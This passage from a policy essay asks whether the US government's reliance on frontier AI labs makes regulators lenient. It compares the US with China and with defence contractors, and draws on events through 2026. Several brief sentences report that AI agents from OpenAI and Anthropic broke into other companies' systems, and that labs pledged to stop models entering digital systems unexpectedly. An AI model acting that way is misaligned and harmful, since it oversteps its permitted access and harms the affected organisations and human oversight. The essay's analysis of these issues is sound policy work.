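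This weakens one remedy critics have proposed. The Council on Foreign Relations suggested that the FTC review the government's own investments for harm to competition, so that an independent agency would police the rest of the executive branch. The idea is sensible, but it depends on the FTC being able to refuse the president.

But the president does not direct everyone who can regulate a lab. California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, and Congress can pass laws over a veto if it has the votes. The claim is therefore roughly right about federal agencies but wrong about American government as a whole.

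### Did deregulation come first?

The hardest step to establish is that all this makes regulators less willing to act. Trump revoked the reporting duties Biden had imposed on 20 January 2025, almost six months before the Pentagon awarded its July contracts, so the contracts cannot have caused that decision. In November 2024, Chatham House's *Silicon Valley's national security pivot will only accelerate* had already reported that he would remove most of Biden's guardrails on AI development, because he thought they would hamper American competitiveness with China.

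The Biden administration also bought AI from the labs while regulating them. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, when the labs still had to report information to the government.

A rival explanation fits these dates better. Trump's officials believed that rules would slow the United States in a race with China, and this belief led them both to drop the rules and to buy from the labs and promote them. Patronage and light regulation would then appear together without either causing the other, and separating the regulators further from the buyers would change very little.

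However, this explains the repeal of the old duties better than it explains why no new ones replaced them. Since the repeal, OpenAI's agents have broken into another company, and Anthropic's models have done similar things. Events like these can change officials' minds about regulation. If officials still hold back, one possible reason is that they now have more to lose by acting. Patronage may have helped prevent new binding rules even though it didn't cause the repeal.

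Biden's record is also a weak test of whether the government would restrict labs it relies on. He required labs to disclose information, which doesn't disrupt anyone's work, and the government relied on their models far less then than it does now. We don't know whether his officials would have suspended a model that a million government employees used.

It is also hard to separate a government's belief that AI is strategically important from its reliance on AI. Chatham House expected that a government that saw AI as a security issue of "almost existential strategic importance" would not want to constrain it much. Officials might come to see AI that way by reading about China, or by watching their own staff grow dependent on it.

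The labs may have encouraged the belief too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says that some people who promote the idea of a race are sincere, while others want government contracts and looser rules. But it says American fears of losing began in 2017, when China published a national AI plan. That was years before the labs had much to sell to the Pentagon, so their lobbying cannot fully explain the belief.

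The government's financial interest has conflicted with a security rule most clearly over chips. Rohac recounts that in April 2025 the administration banned Nvidia from selling its H20 processor to China on national security grounds. By August it had reversed the ban, on condition that Nvidia and AMD give the government 15% of their revenue from China. In December it allowed sales of the H200, which is roughly six times as powerful, in exchange for a 25% share.

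This looks like a regulator trading away a safeguard for money, but officials could also have decided that the ban was a mistake and then asked for payment as well. The same doubt applies to the labs, because explaining why a government was lenient with a company requires knowing what it would have done if it had nothing to gain.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Comparing labs could show whether reliance causes leniency. If it does, officials should be stricter with a lab whose models they don't need. If leniency instead comes from a general belief in light regulation, officials should be lenient with every lab. The evidence so far is mixed. Commerce restricted Anthropic's models while the Pentagon was replacing them, but the FTC sent similar demands to Anthropic and OpenAI on the same day.

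If reliance on AI makes officials lenient, they should have become more lenient as more of the government took it up. Instead, the compulsory acts against labs all came from June 2026 onwards, when federal use was much wider than a year earlier. This counts against a simple version of the theory but doesn't refute it, because the incidents had also become much more serious, and a government can grow stricter overall while still doing less than it would have done without its interest in the labs.

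The best test would come under a president who favoured regulation but inherited the same dependence on the labs. If that administration also spared them after serious failures, a belief in deregulation could not explain the leniency.

Internal records could settle individual cases sooner. An email in which an official objects to a rule because the military needs the model would be strong evidence that patronage had weakened the regulator. A memo that rejects the same rule because it would help China would suggest that the official acted on a belief about competition with China. Political donations also need checking, because what looks like an effect of the government's reliance on a lab might be a reward for political loyalty. Vox noted that OpenAI's leaders had given millions of dollars to support Trump, while Anthropic's chief executive had refused to.

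At present, belief in a race is the better explanation for the 2025 repeal. Patronage is a plausible reason for the lack of binding duties since then, but nobody has shown that it changed any particular decision.

### How the Chinese mechanism differs

Chinese regulators have also been lenient with AI companies. Zhang argues that they do so because the leadership wants the industry to grow, and that they turn harsh when the leadership signals displeasure. The agencies' own need for the companies' products plays little part in this.

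Something similar happened in Washington in February 2026, when civilian agencies dropped Claude within hours of a post by the president. So the closest parallel between the two countries is that agencies follow their leader's signals. What differs is how much stands in the leader's way, as a comparison with an ordinary American defence supplier helps to show:

| | American frontier lab | Chinese AI developer | American weapons maker |
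|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Private; a federal stake is only a proposal | Mostly private, with state funds among the investors in some | Mostly private shareholders |
| Party or state presence inside the firm | No government directors | Usually a Party branch; special state shares in a few subsidiaries of larger groups | No government directors, but federal inspectors and auditors check its work |
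| Legal ability to refuse | Yes, though the government has threatened to use emergency powers | Almost none against security agencies; it can usually choose not to bid for military work | It can choose not to bid, but must give priority to certain defence orders |
| Courts that can rule against the executive | Yes, with split results for Anthropic | In theory, but with almost no hope in a national security case | Yes; suppliers often contest contract decisions |
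| Rule-makers outside the executive's control | Congress and the states | None independent of the Party | Congress, which also sets the weapons budget |
| Public access to contracts | Partial and heavily redacted; classified terms are secret | Notices of unclassified awards, some with prices | Notices and standard clauses; sensitive terms are secret |

The two countries differ least in ownership. Most leading AI developers in both are private, and some of the US government's newer tools resemble Chinese ones. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the US government has gained considerable leverage over companies in which it holds only small stakes, much as a Chinese agency can with a 1% special share. So far it has used these tools on chipmakers, miners and a steel company, not on frontier labs.

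The courts and the independent rule-makers matter much more, although courts that can rule against the president protect only companies willing to sue him. In *Lawless State Capitalism Is No Answer to China's Rise*, Milhaupt and Zhang call law a crucial feature of American capitalism and warn that the administration is eroding it. When the essay appeared, Congress had approved none of the deals that Trump made with companies in the summer of 2025, nobody had challenged them in court, and corporate America had stayed silent.

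American AI labs may be more involved in military work than Chinese ones, contrary to the usual comparison. The public evidence on Chinese procurement mostly shows companies competing for contracts, although Vox describes China's military-civil fusion as compelling private companies to share their innovations with the armed forces. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs have been deeply involved in the country's military industry. It contrasts them with Anthropic, which it says has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency to help with cyber operations against China.

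Even so, researchers at Georgetown University read thousands of the Chinese military's procurement documents and found it prototyping AI for autonomous vehicles and cyber operations, according to Hvylya. Some contracts are also classified, so a lab could be doing far more for the military than outsiders can see.

Beijing also has practical reasons not to control its labs too tightly. The Cairo Review argues that a lab under direct state control could lose its best researchers and fall behind, however much computing power the state gave it. It concludes that China is further from formally taking over its labs than many Americans assume, but steers them more closely than the United States does.

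### What the weapons makers add

Weapons makers depend on the government much more than the labs do by the usual measure, share of revenue. Dubach estimates in *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* that government customers provide 92.5% of Lockheed Martin's revenue and 55% of RTX's, compared with 5% of OpenAI's and 2% of Anthropic's. These figures come from a personal blog and are best treated as rough, but the gap is too large for small errors to matter.

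Heavy dependence on government business does not by itself make a firm part of the state. Lockheed depends on it more than any lab does, yet is still privately owned. The Cairo Review predicts that the labs will end up somewhat like the defence industry, privately owned but with security clearances, reporting duties and an obligation to put the government first in a crisis.

The model suits weapons better than AI, because the military is the main user of missiles but only one of an AI lab's many customers. Boeing is a closer match for a lab, since defence provided 35.8% of its revenue in 2024 and most of the rest came from civilian business. Airline passengers still need a separate regulator, however thoroughly the Pentagon checks Boeing's fighter jets.

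### What happens to a lab that says no

A weapons maker that declines a contract normally loses it. The New York Times' *The AI laden future we feared is already here* said few would have been surprised if the Pentagon had cancelled Anthropic's deal and found another vendor.

The Pentagon went much further when it gave Anthropic the supply-chain label, which no American company had received before, according to Quartz (2026). The R Street Institute's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem* called it "without precedent" to use the label on a domestic company in apparent retaliation for a failed negotiation.

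Ding's comparison is most convincing here, because the government tried to damage business unrelated to the disputed contract. Chinese authorities did something similar to Jack Ma after his speech about financial regulators.

Anthropic had far more options afterwards than Ma did. It kept its limits and won in one of two courts. Vox, which draws the comparison with China, concedes that suing over such a decision would be "unthinkable" for a Chinese firm in the same position. (Vox's parent company has a partnership with OpenAI, and a foundation linked to an early investor in Anthropic helps fund the section that ran the article.)

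Anthropic also gained customers by refusing, whereas a Chinese company could hardly publicise a dispute with the army. Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's store within days, and organisers of a ChatGPT boycott claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken part.

There is a serious argument that a lab should not be able to refuse the government. Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) points out that frontier labs, including Anthropic, have spent years comparing AI to nuclear weapons. If the comparison is right, an elected government has a stronger claim than a company to control the technology. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* replies that a company has a duty to the country to obey the law, but no further obligation to supply the military. These positions are compatible, because Congress could turn the government's claim into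 law.

A lab that refuses to let the government test its models faces no legal penalty. It may face informal pressure, because several AI executives reportedly now believe that officials expect early access to advanced models, according to The Cairo Review. But no lab has suffered for withholding a model from the testers in the way Anthropic suffered for refusing the government as a customer.

A Chinese company that refuses to register its chatbot cannot offer it to the public. China's tests are largely about politics and are no model for a free country. Still, the Chinese government uses its power as a regulator as well as a patron, while the US government has so far used its greatest force against a lab that displeased it as a supplier.

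The relationships are therefore comparable in one important respect: the leadership's approval can decide how government agencies treat a company. They differ in degree, because an American lab that loses that approval can still argue, sue and sell, and can appeal to people the president does not control. Those protections help a lab resist the government, but they do much less to help a regulator resist a president who likes the lab. American regulators could therefore have little independence even while the labs remain quite free.

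### Does closeness make regulators better?

Supporters of cooperation can reply that closeness to the labs improves regulation. A regulator has to understand frontier models to regulate them well, and the labs have most of the knowledge. Officials who test models before release, use them every day and work beside the engineers should be better at spotting a dangerous one. On this view, the Energy Department's weapons scientists and the testers at CAISI are the beginnings of a competent regulator, and keeping them away from the labs would only deprive them of the knowledge they need.

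This is right about testing, but testing is only part of the relationship. Officials don't learn how a model fails by promoting it at a summit or holding shares in its maker, and scientists given free computing credits learn more about using a model than about finding its faults. The government could keep the joint tests and give up much of the rest without losing the expertise.

The expertise is also of limited use without authority, which CAISI still lacks. In June 2026 the government did have a power it was willing to use, but public reporting suggests that the warning about Anthropic's Fable model came from Amazon's cloud division, which hosts the labs' models, rather than from the government's own testing programme. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators" for this reason. They see how people use a model, and they can tell the government things that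 its developer might prefer to keep quiet. But Amazon has its own commercial interests in AI, so its warnings need checking as well.

The White House accord may add less to the government's expertise than the reply assumes. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed at the December meeting to announce how they will make sure that models do not get into digital systems "in unexpected ways". After the break-ins of 2026, a regulator should learn to check such measures. But each lab will hire its own outside auditor, so much of the new knowledge will belong to private firms whose clients are the labs. The government could change this at fairly low cost by requiring the auditors to send their findings to CAISI and by placing some CAISI staff on the audit teams.
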